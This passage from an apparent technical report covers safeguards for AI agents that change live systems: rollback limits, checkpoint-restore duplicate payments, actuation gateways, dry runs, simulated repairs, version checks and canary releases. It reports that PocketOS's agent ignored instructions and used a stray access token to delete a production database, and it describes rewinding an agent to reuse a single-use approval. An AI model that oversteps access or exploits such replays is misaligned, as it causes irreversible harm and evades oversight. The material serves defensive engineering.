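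The size of the gain depends partly on the test. Zhuang and colleagues built the tasks around routine operations that the tools themselves can't reverse, such as dropping a database column, and required each task to fail if its steps were done in the wrong order. After each submission, a checker also showed the agent the first requirement it had failed, but a live service has no such checker. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

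AgentRewind restores only the working directory. It could recover a settings file on the agent's own machine, but not a connection limit that the agent has already sent to Kubernetes. To reverse that change, the agent needs one of the other kinds of undo, and both must restore the state from the same moment.

A rollback can also make the agent's notes false. After the limit goes back to 50, the note "the limit is 80" is wrong, but "at 80 the database slowed down under normal traffic" is still worth knowing. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, keep a memory outside the checkpoints and exclude from it any claim about the current state. It holds the goal, facts about how the environment behaves, the history of earlier attempts, and the reasons the last one failed. The agent must treat anything it observed as a result of an undone action as history and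 check it again. Their method, which also chooses when and how far to roll back, raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives they tested.

Few researchers have studied how agents recover state. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call rollback "the rarest capability". They found much more about how agents accumulate and retrieve state than about how they recover it.

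### A payment made twice

Restoring an agent can also make it repeat something it has already done. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a unique reference, and the bank makes the transfer. The agent then contacts a receipt service, which sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The agent program automatically restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now has no memory of the payment, so it pays again, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

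Banks and payment companies normally refuse to pay a request if they have already processed one with the same reference. This works for an ordinary program that saves its reference and sends the same one on a retry. But a language model writes the request afresh and makes up a different reference, so the bank treats the retry as a second legitimate payment. Even with the model's randomness setting at zero, small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output.

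Zheng and colleagues tried this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Qwen3-32B model and connected to a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. A more careful model might check the bank's records before paying, but it would have no reason to in the restored context. For all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, the researchers also found complaints about repeated or stale side effects, including repeated charges and resent emails.

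If Bob controls the receipt service, he could exploit this by crashing the agent after every payment. Approvals have a similar weakness. An employee could get a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data, let the agent use it, rewind the agent, and have it delete another customer's data with the same approval. The attack worked in both trials in which the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

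As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a separate program between the agent and its tools that records every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the record. If the two differ only in details such as the reference or the time, ACRFence returns the saved response instead of repeating the call. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, it blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of work. It also warns the agent about approvals it has already used.

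Zheng and colleagues have not yet built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be fooled. Two parts of the idea are sound without that model. First, the record of released effects must be stored outside the checkpoint, or the restore will erase it. Second, an ordinary program, rather than the model, can create the reference by combining the order number with the purpose of the payment. A retried refund for order 4417 then carries the same reference as the first, so the bank's own check works again.

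### When somebody else has written since

Restoring a good snapshot probably does harm most often when a colleague has used the system since it was taken. Waghmare and Sufi, whose recovery levels the previous section described, tested this with small files. An agent edited a file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version to work out who changed what.

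| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No action | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | No action | No action |

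The results were the same for all four test files. "No action" in the table means that the undo failed safely and somebody still has to remove the agent's edit.

The researchers got a stranger result with Git, which stores a project's history as a series of saved changes called commits. The agent made a commit, and a colleague then made another. The researchers ran the usual command for stepping back by one commit, which the agent had prepared to undo its own change. Because the colleague's commit was now the latest, the command removed it from the history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk.

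A Kubernetes rollback can also discard someone else's later change. Suppose the agent's change to the order service is revision 7 and a colleague's security fix is revision 8. By default, the undo command returns to revision 7, which drops the fix and keeps the agent's change. Rolling back to revision 6 drops both. To keep the fix, the agent has to create a new revision that reverses only its own change.

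In a database, the loss can be invisible. In an SQLite test, the agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo dropped the table. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a check comparing the states before and after would have passed even though the colleague's row was gone.

The experiments also included a conditional update, an undo that avoids this. For the connection limit, it might be `UPDATE settings SET value = 50 WHERE name = 'pool_limit' AND value = 80`. If somebody has since changed the limit to 60, the command matches nothing and leaves the 60 in place. In the tests, such updates restored the old value when nobody had changed that row, even if other rows had changed, and preserved any later value a colleague had set.

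A conditional update can still fail to detect that someone is relying on the new value without changing it. A colleague might see that the limit is 80 and remove 50 replicas because fewer now suffice. The value is still 80, so the update goes ahead, and the remaining replicas may not handle the load. The experiments were also small and had writers take turns, so they don't show what happens when a colleague writes at the same moment as the undo.

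### When other changes have landed since

Engineers have long dealt with bad releases by returning to the "last known good" version. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that this is becoming risky at Google and elsewhere because AI is helping people write code faster, and some organisations are aiming for four times as many changes. If dozens of changes have gone out since the good version, returning to it may also remove a security patch or an important bug fix. They call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem (a pull request is a proposed code change).

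How much a rollback removes depends on how often the team releases and how long it takes to notice a fault. A team that notices a fault after six hours usually has one change to undo if it releases once a day, and about ten if it releases 40 times a day. At the faster rate, Kubernetes' default of ten old revisions would cover only the last six hours, so a team that took a day to notice a fault would have no saved version from before the fault.

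Google's engineers recommend two alternatives: relying heavily on feature flags, so that an agent can switch off the faulty code and leave the other changes running, and fixing forward, which means repairing the bad change with another change. The engineers want AI to generate and release these patches quickly enough to use during an incident.

There is a strong case for flags, because switching one off removes the least and takes effect the fastest. Fixing forward has a weaker case, since Papapanagiotou and colleagues present it as a future direction and give no results. A patch is also riskier than a revert, because if the diagnosis is wrong, the service ends up with two bad changes.

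Once a team has removed a database column that the old code needs, that code can't run, so the team has to fix the new version instead of rolling back. When a rollback is possible, an agent could first list what it would remove. If the list contains only minor features, rolling back is probably still the better choice. If it contains a security patch, the agent can reverse only the bad change, but the result is a new version and needs the same testing as a patch.

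### When the overload outlasts its cause

A rollback can restore every setting exactly and still leave the service down. Engineers call this a metastable failure, in which an overload sustains itself after its original cause has gone, often through retries.

Suppose the order service can complete 12,000 requests a second and customers send 10,000. Their apps wait two seconds for an answer and then try again, up to three attempts in all. A bad change halves the service's capacity for a minute. Requests queue, the apps time out and retry, and soon every purchase produces three requests, so the service receives 30,000 a second.

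The agent notices and rolls back its change, which returns capacity to 12,000. But the queue has already filled to its limit of 60,000 requests, so a new request waits five seconds, and by then the app has timed out. The replicas keep working at full speed on requests that nobody is waiting for. Every customer sees a failure, and every failure brings more retries, so the service still receives two and a half times what it can handle after the rollback.

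To break the loop, somebody has to shed load, which means rejecting some requests immediately, with little processing, before they join the queue. The service must accept fewer than 4,000 customers a second so that it can keep up even if each of them uses all three attempts. At 3,500 customers a second, the worst case is 10,500 requests a second, and the queue shrinks by 1,500 a second. After 24 seconds it is down to 24,000 requests, which the service can clear in two seconds. Answers now arrive in time and the retries stop, so the agent can let the other customers back in gradually.

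Turning away 65% of customers for half a minute is better than failing all of them indefinitely. But refusing customers can backfire, as it did at YouTube in 2016. Apps have to respond to a refusal by waiting, because otherwise the refused customers will retry at once.

An agent can easily misread this kind of failure. It rolls back, sees no improvement, and concludes that its change was harmless. If it then reapplies the change or starts another repair, it adds a second problem to a system that needed less traffic.

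### Backups that nobody has restored

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the reality television series *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere on 22 November. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server and that nobody could recover the files (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The newspaper put the loss at hundreds of days of work (Euronews, 2026, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season*).

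The broadcaster, TV4, denies that AI was involved. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4's own investigation blamed human error, and that its programme director attributed the loss to a failed backup. The case is therefore poor evidence about agents but better evidence about backups. The raw footage survived, so editors can re-edit the series, but viewers will have to wait until 2027.

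A backup can fail without anyone noticing until they need to restore it. The copying job may have stopped months ago, or may have left out a disk added later. The key to an encrypted copy may be missing. PocketOS had backups, but the request that deleted its data also left PocketOS unable to access them. The only convincing check is to restore the backup on a separate machine and look for recent data in it.

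### A test for a usable undo

With every method in this section, an agent should rely on an undo only if someone has run it, timed it, and made sure it won't damage work other people have done since the agent's change.

Testing an undo by running it matters because it can depend on details that its description leaves out. Waghmare and Sufi found that the documented undo for a Git commit worked in ordinary cases but lost information when a merge was in progress. When they closed and reopened a browser tab containing unsaved text, the text from an ordinary text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. For the order service, the agent could test the undo by changing one replica's connection limit from 50 to 80 and back to 50, then confirming that the replica uses 50 connections again.

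The longer an undo takes, the more harm a mistake can do. If a bad change makes half of the order service's 10,000 requests a second fail until it is undone, 25,000 requests fail with a five-second feature flag, three million with a ten-minute rolling update, and about 12.5 million with the 42-minute database restore. PocketOS's nine-second deletion led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

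To protect other people's work, the agent saves the version number or value that its change produced and compares it with the current one immediately before undoing anything. If they match, it can undo the change, though somebody may have come to rely on it. If they differ, it should reverse only its own change if it can separate that from the later one. If it can't, it should leave the system alone and ask the person who made the later change.

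## Checking a change just before it is applied

An agent may ignore its instructions, as PocketOS's did, so some companies put a second program, called an actuation gateway, between the agent and the live system. The gateway checks every change the agent proposes and either carries it out or blocks it.

An agent is a poor judge of its own plan because, if it has misread the fault, the same mistake will probably make the plan look safe. A gateway can be an ordinary program that applies fixed rules, so engineers can test it. It also stays in place when the company replaces the model, which is one of the main reasons Papapanagiotou and colleagues give for separating the gateway from the model at Google.

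Google had a similar service long before it had these agents. Schulman and Perot (2018) describe a central safety checker, set up in 2009, for automation that upgrades machines, drains storage or shuts down racks. Faults with different causes did damage in the same way, so one set of sanity checks and rate limits could guard against all of them.

A gateway gives no protection if the agent can bypass it, for example with a stray access token like the one PocketOS's agent found. Under Google's rules, each agent has its own identity, separate from its developers' identities, and gets access only when it needs it.

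### One request through Google's gateway

Google calls its gateway Actus. Suppose the order service ran at Google, 40 of its 200 replicas were failing some requests, and an agent proposed to drain them. The request would go roughly like this:

1. The agent picks a tool from a registry of permitted ones, such as draining traffic or adding capacity. It can't submit a script of its own.
2. Actus fills in the missing details and turns the request into a concrete plan. "The failing replicas" becomes a list of 40 names.
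3. Actus does a dry run to predict what the plan would change.
4. Actus checks that the action targets an open incident. This would stop an agent that had wandered off its task to tidy up something else.
5. Actus looks for other actions under way. If another program is restarting 20 healthy replicas, draining 40 more would leave only 140.
6. Actus checks capacity. If each replica can handle 60 requests a second, the remaining 160 can handle 9,600. Customers send 10,000, so Actus refuses. The agent could propose draining 30 instead, which leaves room for 10,200.
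7. Actus applies a rate limit that covers all callers together, because ten small drains can do as much harm as one large one.

If the risk looks high, Actus can also send the request to a person.

These checks must use the current state of the system. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026), in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, point out that rolling back a program is generally safe but may be unsafe while the service is receiving new settings. Google's command-line agent therefore has a policy layer in addition to the risk label on each tool. A policy might forbid restarting a service everywhere at once during peak traffic.

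Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many harmful actions Actus has blocked, or how many useful ones. The argument for using it is based on the failures it is designed to prevent.

### What a dry run cannot reveal

In a dry run, Kubernetes puts a request through every normal stage except storage. It checks permissions, validates the fields, runs any policy programs the company has installed, and returns the record it would have saved. This catches a misspelt field or a forbidden change. Some generated values, such as timestamps and assigned network addresses, will differ in the real run.

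A dry run proves very little about a change to the order service's connection limit. If the limit is in a ConfigMap, Kubernetes treats it as text and will accept "80", "8000" or "eighty". During the dry run, no replica restarts and no customer's request uses the new limit, so the test can't show the database slowing down under 16,000 connections.

A dry run can also miss problems that arise between steps. Kubernetes has no transaction that covers several objects, so a plan that changes three objects requires three separate requests. Each request may pass its dry run even if the service can't work when only the first two changes have been applied.

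### Trying a repair in a copy of the system

A more ambitious check is to apply the repair to a copy of the system and observe the result. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, a program that does this. A language model reads a diagnosis, a map of service dependencies, and recent measurements, then proposes repairs of five kinds: restart, drain, shift traffic, limit the request rate, or roll back settings.

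GuardedAct applies each proposal to a copy made of stubs, small stand-in programs that replay the last five minutes of measurements. It simulates the next 60 seconds and calculates a blast radius, *B*. To do this, it multiplies each service's share of traffic (from 0 to 1) by the fraction of the minute that the service spends degraded, then adds the results for all services within three steps of the target. A service counts as degraded if its 99th-percentile response time rises by more than 50% or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

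GuardedAct then works out its rollback confidence:

Rollback confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*B*max is the largest blast radius among the proposals for the same incident. The reversibility score, *r*, depends only on the kind of action. It is 0.90 for rolling back settings, 0.45 for rate limiting, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining and 0.10 for restarting. GuardedAct automatically carries out proposals with a confidence of at least 0.6 and asks a person about the rest.

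Suppose a repair would degrade one service with a weight of 1 for 30 seconds and another with a weight of 0.5 for 15 seconds. *B* is then 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. If the worst proposal scores 1.25, the ratio is 0.5. A restart would get 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and go to a person, while shifting traffic would get 0.65 and go ahead, even though the predicted harm is the same.

The formula can approve seriously harmful changes. The ratio can't exceed 1, so confidence never falls below *r*. A settings rollback therefore always scores at least 0.90 and goes ahead, even if it takes down every service in the copy. The score is also relative, so a very harmful drain can pass if another proposal is at least twice as bad.

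Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a sample social network with 30 running components. They injected five kinds of fault, 100 times each, and compared four methods. The language model they used was about as capable as GPT-4, which is far behind current models.

| Method | Recovered within 5 minutes | Healthy services harmed | Average recovery time | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
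| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Model limited to five kinds of action | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

More than half of the reduction in harm came from limiting the model to five kinds of action, which is much simpler than building a copy. The recovery times also look too short. GuardedAct took 8.8 seconds longer than the limited model, and the simulation accounts for 8.2 of those seconds. That leaves almost no time for people to review 35% of the actions, so a real team would recover more slowly.

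Operators can trade safety against autonomy by moving the threshold. When Cai and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%. But recovery also fell, from 94% to 65%, and the share of actions sent to a person rose from 5% to 80%.

The copy resembled the live system only loosely. It had the same dependency map and replayed real measurements, but its stubs didn't run the services' code. Stubs of the order service wouldn't compete for a database's locks and memory unless programmed to, so a test in the copy could easily miss the danger of raising the connection limit. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the copy can't capture all runtime behaviour and that the map may be incomplete. A repair aimed at the wrong service can also look harmless in the copy and go ahead. The live system was also a benchmark, with no real customers.

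*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) describes running the recovery actions on a closer copy, which reproduces the affected machines, services and settings. This can show whether a command works. To show how the order service behaves under load, the copy would also need a database of similar size and 10,000 realistic requests a second.

### How an old plan took down DynamoDB

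A check shows the system's state only at the moment it runs, and that state may change before the write. In October 2025, a delay between check and write took down DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, in the Northern Virginia region. The programs responsible were conventional automation and did not use a language model.

Customers' programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. Amazon changes these addresses constantly as it adds capacity and works around failures. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that make these changes. A planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic and how much, and an enactor applies the latest plan to DNS. Three enactors run independently so that updates continue if one fails.

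The outage went as follows:

1. One enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the plan in place. It made this check only once, at the start.
2. The enactor then fell far behind. Meanwhile, the planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second enactor applied one of the newest plans everywhere and started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. The delayed enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
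5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. DynamoDB's name still existed, but its DNS record was empty.

In Kazuya's transcript *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explains the delay. An enactor needed a lock to update each name, and if another enactor held it, the first one waited and tried again. These failures were normally spread across the enactors, but this time the same one repeatedly failed to get the lock. The team had known that an older plan might briefly replace a newer one and accepted this because the next update would correct it. They hadn't considered that the plan might be old enough for the clean-up to delete.

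A recovery feature prevented later updates from correcting the error. Whenever an enactor installed a plan, the same transaction updated a rollback record to point to the plan being replaced, so that an operator could return to it quickly. With the active plan gone, the rollback record had nothing to point to. The code couldn't handle this, so the whole transaction failed for every new plan.

The record became empty at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers identified DNS as the source at 12:38 am and restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 am. Customers could connect again by 2:40 am, as their saved copies of the empty answer expired. Many of the team's tools relied on a working enactor, which slowed the repair. Other Amazon services that depended on DynamoDB had trouble until the following afternoon.

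Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that all five mechanisms involved were there to improve reliability: the spare enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transaction and the rollback record. Amazon later built a mathematical model of the system and found that the flaw came from changes made after the original design, so even a perfect review of that design would have missed it.

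AWS switched off the planner and enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race condition and added protection against applying incorrect plans. The addresses already in DNS kept working in the meantime. According to Howard, the fix was in every region by 28 October.

### Refusing the old plan when it arrives

AWS's summary doesn't spell out the fix, but the standard remedy is to check the plan's number as part of the write. Suppose plan 9 is in place:

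| Time | Event | If the enactor checks only beforehand | If the store checks during the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Enactor A prepares to apply plan 10 | 10 is newer than 9, so A goes ahead | A goes ahead |
| 12:00:20 | Enactor B applies plan 12 | Plan 12 is in place | Plan 12 is in place |
| 12:00:30 | A's write of plan 10 arrives | Plan 10 replaces plan 12 | The store refuses, and plan 12 stays |

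In a database, A's write might be a conditional update: `UPDATE endpoint SET plan = 10 WHERE plan < 10`. This works like the update for undoing a connection limit. The database makes the comparison and the change as one operation, so no other write can happen between them. If an operator wants to return to plan 10, the planner can reissue its contents as plan 13.

A lock stops two programs from writing at the same moment, but it doesn't solve this problem alone, because A can wait for the lock and then write an old plan, as happened at Amazon. Also, if the program holding the lock crashes, no other program can write until somebody removes the lock.

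A lease is a lock that expires after a set time, such as 30 seconds. But its holder may pause for longer than that and then continue as if it still held the lock. Kleppmann (2016) notes that some programs have stopped for minutes while clearing unused memory, and that in one incident at GitHub the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't prevent this, because the pause can come between the check and the write. A 30-second lease could easily expire while a language-model agent composes its next command.

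Kleppmann's solution is to number the leases. If the first holder gets lease 33 and pauses, a second holder can get lease 34 and write. The store records 34 and rejects the first holder's late write, which is marked 33. The store has to do the checking because the paused program doesn't detect that its lease has expired.

Kubernetes offers a similar check. Every object has a version identifier that changes with each write. If an agent replaces an object and supplies an old identifier, Kubernetes rejects the write with a "409 Conflict" error. A patch, which changes only some of the fields, is checked this way only if it includes the identifier.

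The clean-up at Amazon also needed a check, to make sure it never deleted the plan in use. This check is harder because the clean-up changes one record, but whether the change is safe depends on another. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), a different team from ACRFence's, tested an equivalent case in the PostgreSQL database. One program deleted a file record while another was adding a reference to it. The deletion command included a check for references, but it wrongly deleted the record in all 100 trials in which the two programs overlapped, because the check couldn't detect the unfinished write. When both programs had to take the same lock first, the deletion was never wrong. The lock added about 0.2 milliseconds.

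### Changes that don't matter

Version checks can block safe writes, because they refuse a write after any change to the object, even a harmless one. Suppose the agent reads the order service's settings at version 17, and a colleague then adds a comment, which creates version 18. The limit is still 50 and the repair is as safe as before, but a version check refuses it.

Zheng and colleagues tested 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role, by having another program change the data just before each write. Some changes made the operation unsafe and others didn't. When the researchers forced the change to occur between an ordinary check and the write, 45.5% of all writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. Version checks made during the write allowed no unsafe writes but blocked 80% of the writes where the change was harmless.

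A condition check did better. As part of the write, it tests the facts that make the action safe, such as "the limit is still 50 and no release is under way". In the same trials it allowed no unsafe writes and blocked none of the harmless cases. But it covers only the conditions someone thought to list. When the researchers tried five dangers that the conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval, the condition check missed all five, while a version check caught three. An agent could use version checks by default and condition checks for objects that change constantly.

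The forced timing makes ordinary checks look less effective than they usually are. When other changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with a check immediately before the write, compared with up to 66% without a check. Most of the danger comes from changes that arrive during the long gap while the agent is thinking. A team that can't check during the write should still check immediately before it, but if a service makes thousands of changes a day, another change will eventually arrive in the short gap between the check and the write.

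The gateway should record the version number itself rather than ask the model for it. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version from the one it had seen. If the model has seen version 17 but writes 18, and an unsafe change has just created version 18, the check passes. This led to unsafe writes in 14.7% of that model's decisions. There were no unsafe writes when the surrounding software recorded the version at the time of reading.

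The content of a refusal message also affects how often models retry a blocked action. After actions that had become unsafe were blocked, four small models tried again 48.2% of the time when the message mentioned only a version change and came with possibly outdated data. The rate fell to 26.6% with current data, and to 1.6% when the message gave the failed condition and the value found. The gateway must still refuse any repeated attempts.

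Changing only the agent helps less. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built 66 tasks in which data could change between an agent's check and its action. Rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes, and tools that merge the check with the action together lowered the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

### Limits on how much automation may remove

Even an up-to-date decision can be wrong on a large scale if the measurements behind it are wrong. During the October 2025 outage, Amazon's load balancers began bringing new servers into service before the servers had received their network settings. Healthy equipment failed health checks and automation removed it, leaving some applications without enough capacity. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 am, and AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks.

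In 2017, an incorrect command removed too many servers from S3, Amazon's storage service. Amazon then changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity.

A minimum replica count limits the damage automation can do, and a rate limit gives people time to notice the problem. Suppose an order service has 200 replicas and must keep at least 170, and automation may drain at most ten every five minutes. If a broken health check reports that all 200 have failed, the automation drains 30 over ten minutes and then stops, leaving enough replicas to carry the traffic. Without the limits, it would drain all 200.

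The gateway has to count removals by all agents together. If three agents each drained 30 replicas, they would leave 110, enough for only 6,600 of the 10,000 requests a second. The minimum should also change with traffic, since the service may need far fewer replicas at night.

The limits will sometimes block a good repair. If 100 replicas really are corrupting orders, the gateway will let an agent drain only 30 of them, and a person has to authorise the rest. The other 70 could corrupt more orders in the meantime, but when half of a service appears to fail at once, somebody should check whether the measurements are right before draining it.

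## Releasing a change in stages and measuring health at each

A gateway can block a plainly unsafe change, but it can't test how a permitted change will behave under real traffic. An engineer or agent can test this with a canary, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version so that fewer requests fail if it is faulty. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails 20% of the requests it receives but gets only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail.

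### Stages and waits in practice

Amazon has published unusually exact numbers. Clare Liguori, an Amazon engineer, describes them in an article that AWS (2021) submitted to NIST, the US standards agency. Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres that should fail independently. A typical change spreads like this:

1. It goes to "one box", a single machine or container that serves at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone.
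2. It goes to the rest of that zone, replacing at most 33% of the machines at a time.
3. It goes to the region's other zones, one by one. The team chooses a first region with few requests, so that a bad change hurts few customers.
4. It goes to a busy region, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code.
5. It goes to three regions at once, then up to 12, then all the others. Each group of regions starts with one box again.

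The release system waits at least an hour after each one-box stage, at least 12 hours after the first region, and two to four hours after each later group. The longest wait comes early, when the team knows least about the change. Some waits also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function. If an alarm goes off during a wait, the system rolls the change back automatically.

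Releasing a change to one zone at a time also limits the damage it can do. Amazon's services keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of a zone, so they can absorb the damage from a bad change confined to one. AWS calls releasing to one zone at a time one of the most important rules for its own releases.

Other companies release changes at very different speeds. GitHub (2021) described stages of 2% and 20% with five-minute timers. The web-hosting company Vercel spends six hours at each of four stages, according to paddo (2026) in *The Rollback Is the Product*. Microsoft uses several speeds within one service, Azure Front Door, which carries traffic between the internet and customers' websites. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) give the usual times for this service in *Azure Front Door*.

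| Change | Stages | Time to reach everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Front Door's own software | Several, of growing size | Two to three weeks |
| Most Amazon services | One box, one zone, one region, groups of regions | Four or five working days |
| Vercel | 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, then all | One day |
| GitHub in 2021 | 2%, 20%, then all | About ten minutes of waiting |
| Azure Front Door customers' settings, before October 2025 | Several, of growing size | 5 to 10 minutes |

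The last row is so short because customers who change a routing rule expect it to work almost immediately.

Google's chapter recommends basing the canary's length on the release schedule, so a team that releases weekly can run a longer one than a team that releases 20 times a day. It also advises running one canary at a time, since overlapping canaries can distort each other's measurements. A canary that runs at a quiet hour will probably miss faults that appear only under heavy load.

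An agent repairing a fault can't take five days, so Amazon's rules for urgent changes are a better model. The release system normally blocks new releases while an alarm is active, but engineers can override this to end an incident. The change still goes through every stage in order, but with shorter waits. Very experienced engineers review it, and somebody watches the release. For the order service, the agent might raise the connection limit on two of the 200 replicas, then 20, then 66, then all of them.

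### Comparing the canary with a control group

Suppose the two canary replicas start failing 0.2% of requests instead of the usual 0.1%. The new limit may be responsible, or the payment company may be having a brief problem that affects all 200 replicas. The agent can tell these apart by measuring two unchanged replicas over the same period. If their error rate has also doubled, the new limit probably isn't the cause.

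Google's chapter warns against comparing the canary with its own past, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measurement. A Monday release, for example, would be compared with a weekend. The comparison can also make a failed repair look successful, because faults often clear by themselves. An agent that looks only at before and after may credit its own change with the recovery and then spread a useless or harmful setting to the whole service.

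The control group should resemble the canary in everything except the change. A replica that has just restarted has empty caches and may be slow for several minutes. If the new limit requires a restart, the agent should also restart the two control replicas with the old limit. Both groups also need the same mix of machines and customers.

Each group has to be measured separately. In Google's example, a canary that fails 20% of requests raises the overall error rate to 1%, which can look like ordinary noise on a chart of the whole service. Amazon therefore gives each one-box stage its own alarms. The averaging period also matters, because if a canary has run for 30 minutes and the agent checks "errors in the past hour", half of that hour came before the change.

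Google recommends choosing a few signals that reflect what users experience, perhaps a dozen at most. For a web service, the best are usually the error rate and latency. Processor use is a poor choice because a new version can use more processor time without affecting users, and engineers learn to ignore an alarm that often goes off for no reason. Errors also need careful interpretation, since a "page not found" response may mean that the new version has lost a page or that somebody has shared a wrong address on a popular forum.

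*Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for the open-source release tool Spinnaker, suggests measuring latency, errors and saturation. For the connection limit, the agent would compare failed orders and the slowest 1% of requests in each group, and check how busy the database is. Some tools combine the signals into one number, similar to the severity score an agent can use to decide whether to undo a step. Kayenta, which Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* describes as a successor to Netflix's internal canary system, runs statistical tests on each signal and gives the canary an overall score. Spinnaker's guide suggests starting with a pass mark of 95, which the team then adjusts to its own traffic.

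### How many requests the canary needs

The two canary replicas together receive 100 requests a second, 1% of the total. At the normal error rate, one of those requests fails every ten seconds. If the change doubles the rate, one fails every five. After half a minute, the agent would expect six failures instead of three, a difference that could easily occur by chance.

The standard formula for the number of requests needed in each group is:

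*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the control's error rate and *p*₂ is the canary's. The value of *z*₁ sets the false alarm rate, and is 1.96 for a 5% chance of finding a difference in either direction when none exists. The value of *z*₂ sets how often the test catches a real difference, and is 0.84 for an 80% chance, which means the test misses one real doubling in five.

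For error rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 requests in each group. With that many requests, the control should have about 24 failures and the canary about 47. The gap between two such counts typically varies by about eight by chance, so a gap of 23 is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

At 100 requests a second, finding this fault takes just under four minutes. A canary that receives one request a second needs 6.5 hours. Smaller faults take much longer to find, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of requests needed.

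| Canary's error rate (control 0.1%) | Requests in each group | Time at 100 a second | Time at 1 a second | Extra failures in the canary | Extra failures if the change had gone everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 1,650,000 | 4.6 hours | 19 days | 165 | 16,500 |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 3.9 minutes | 6.5 hours | 24 | 2,350 |
| 1% | 1,060 | 11 seconds | 18 minutes | 10 | 950 |

The last two columns show the benefit of the canary. In the four minutes it takes to detect a doubling, the canary causes about 24 extra failed requests. A full release would have produced about 2,350 in that time, and without a control group the agent still couldn't be sure what caused them.

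The canary's size has little effect on the harm done by the test itself. Detecting the doubling takes 23,500 requests, and therefore about 24 extra failures, whether the requests arrive in four minutes or 6.5 hours. A large canary is dangerous when a fault is severe and the agent reacts slowly. If a change breaks 20% of requests and the agent's measurements arrive a minute late, 1,200 requests fail before the agent can react with a 1% canary, compared with nearly 40,000 with a 33% canary.

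### Checking the results as they arrive

The agent should be able to stop a badly broken canary without waiting four minutes for the 23,500 requests the formula requires. But if it repeats the ordinary test as data comes in and stops at the first alarming result, it will raise too many false alarms. Random variation moves the canary's count above and below the control's, and each check is another chance to catch it at a high point. With ten evenly spaced checks, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 19%, and with 20 it rises to about 25%.

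A sequential test avoids this. Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s for inspecting wartime supplies. The test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results would be if the change were harmful with how probable they would be if it were harmless.

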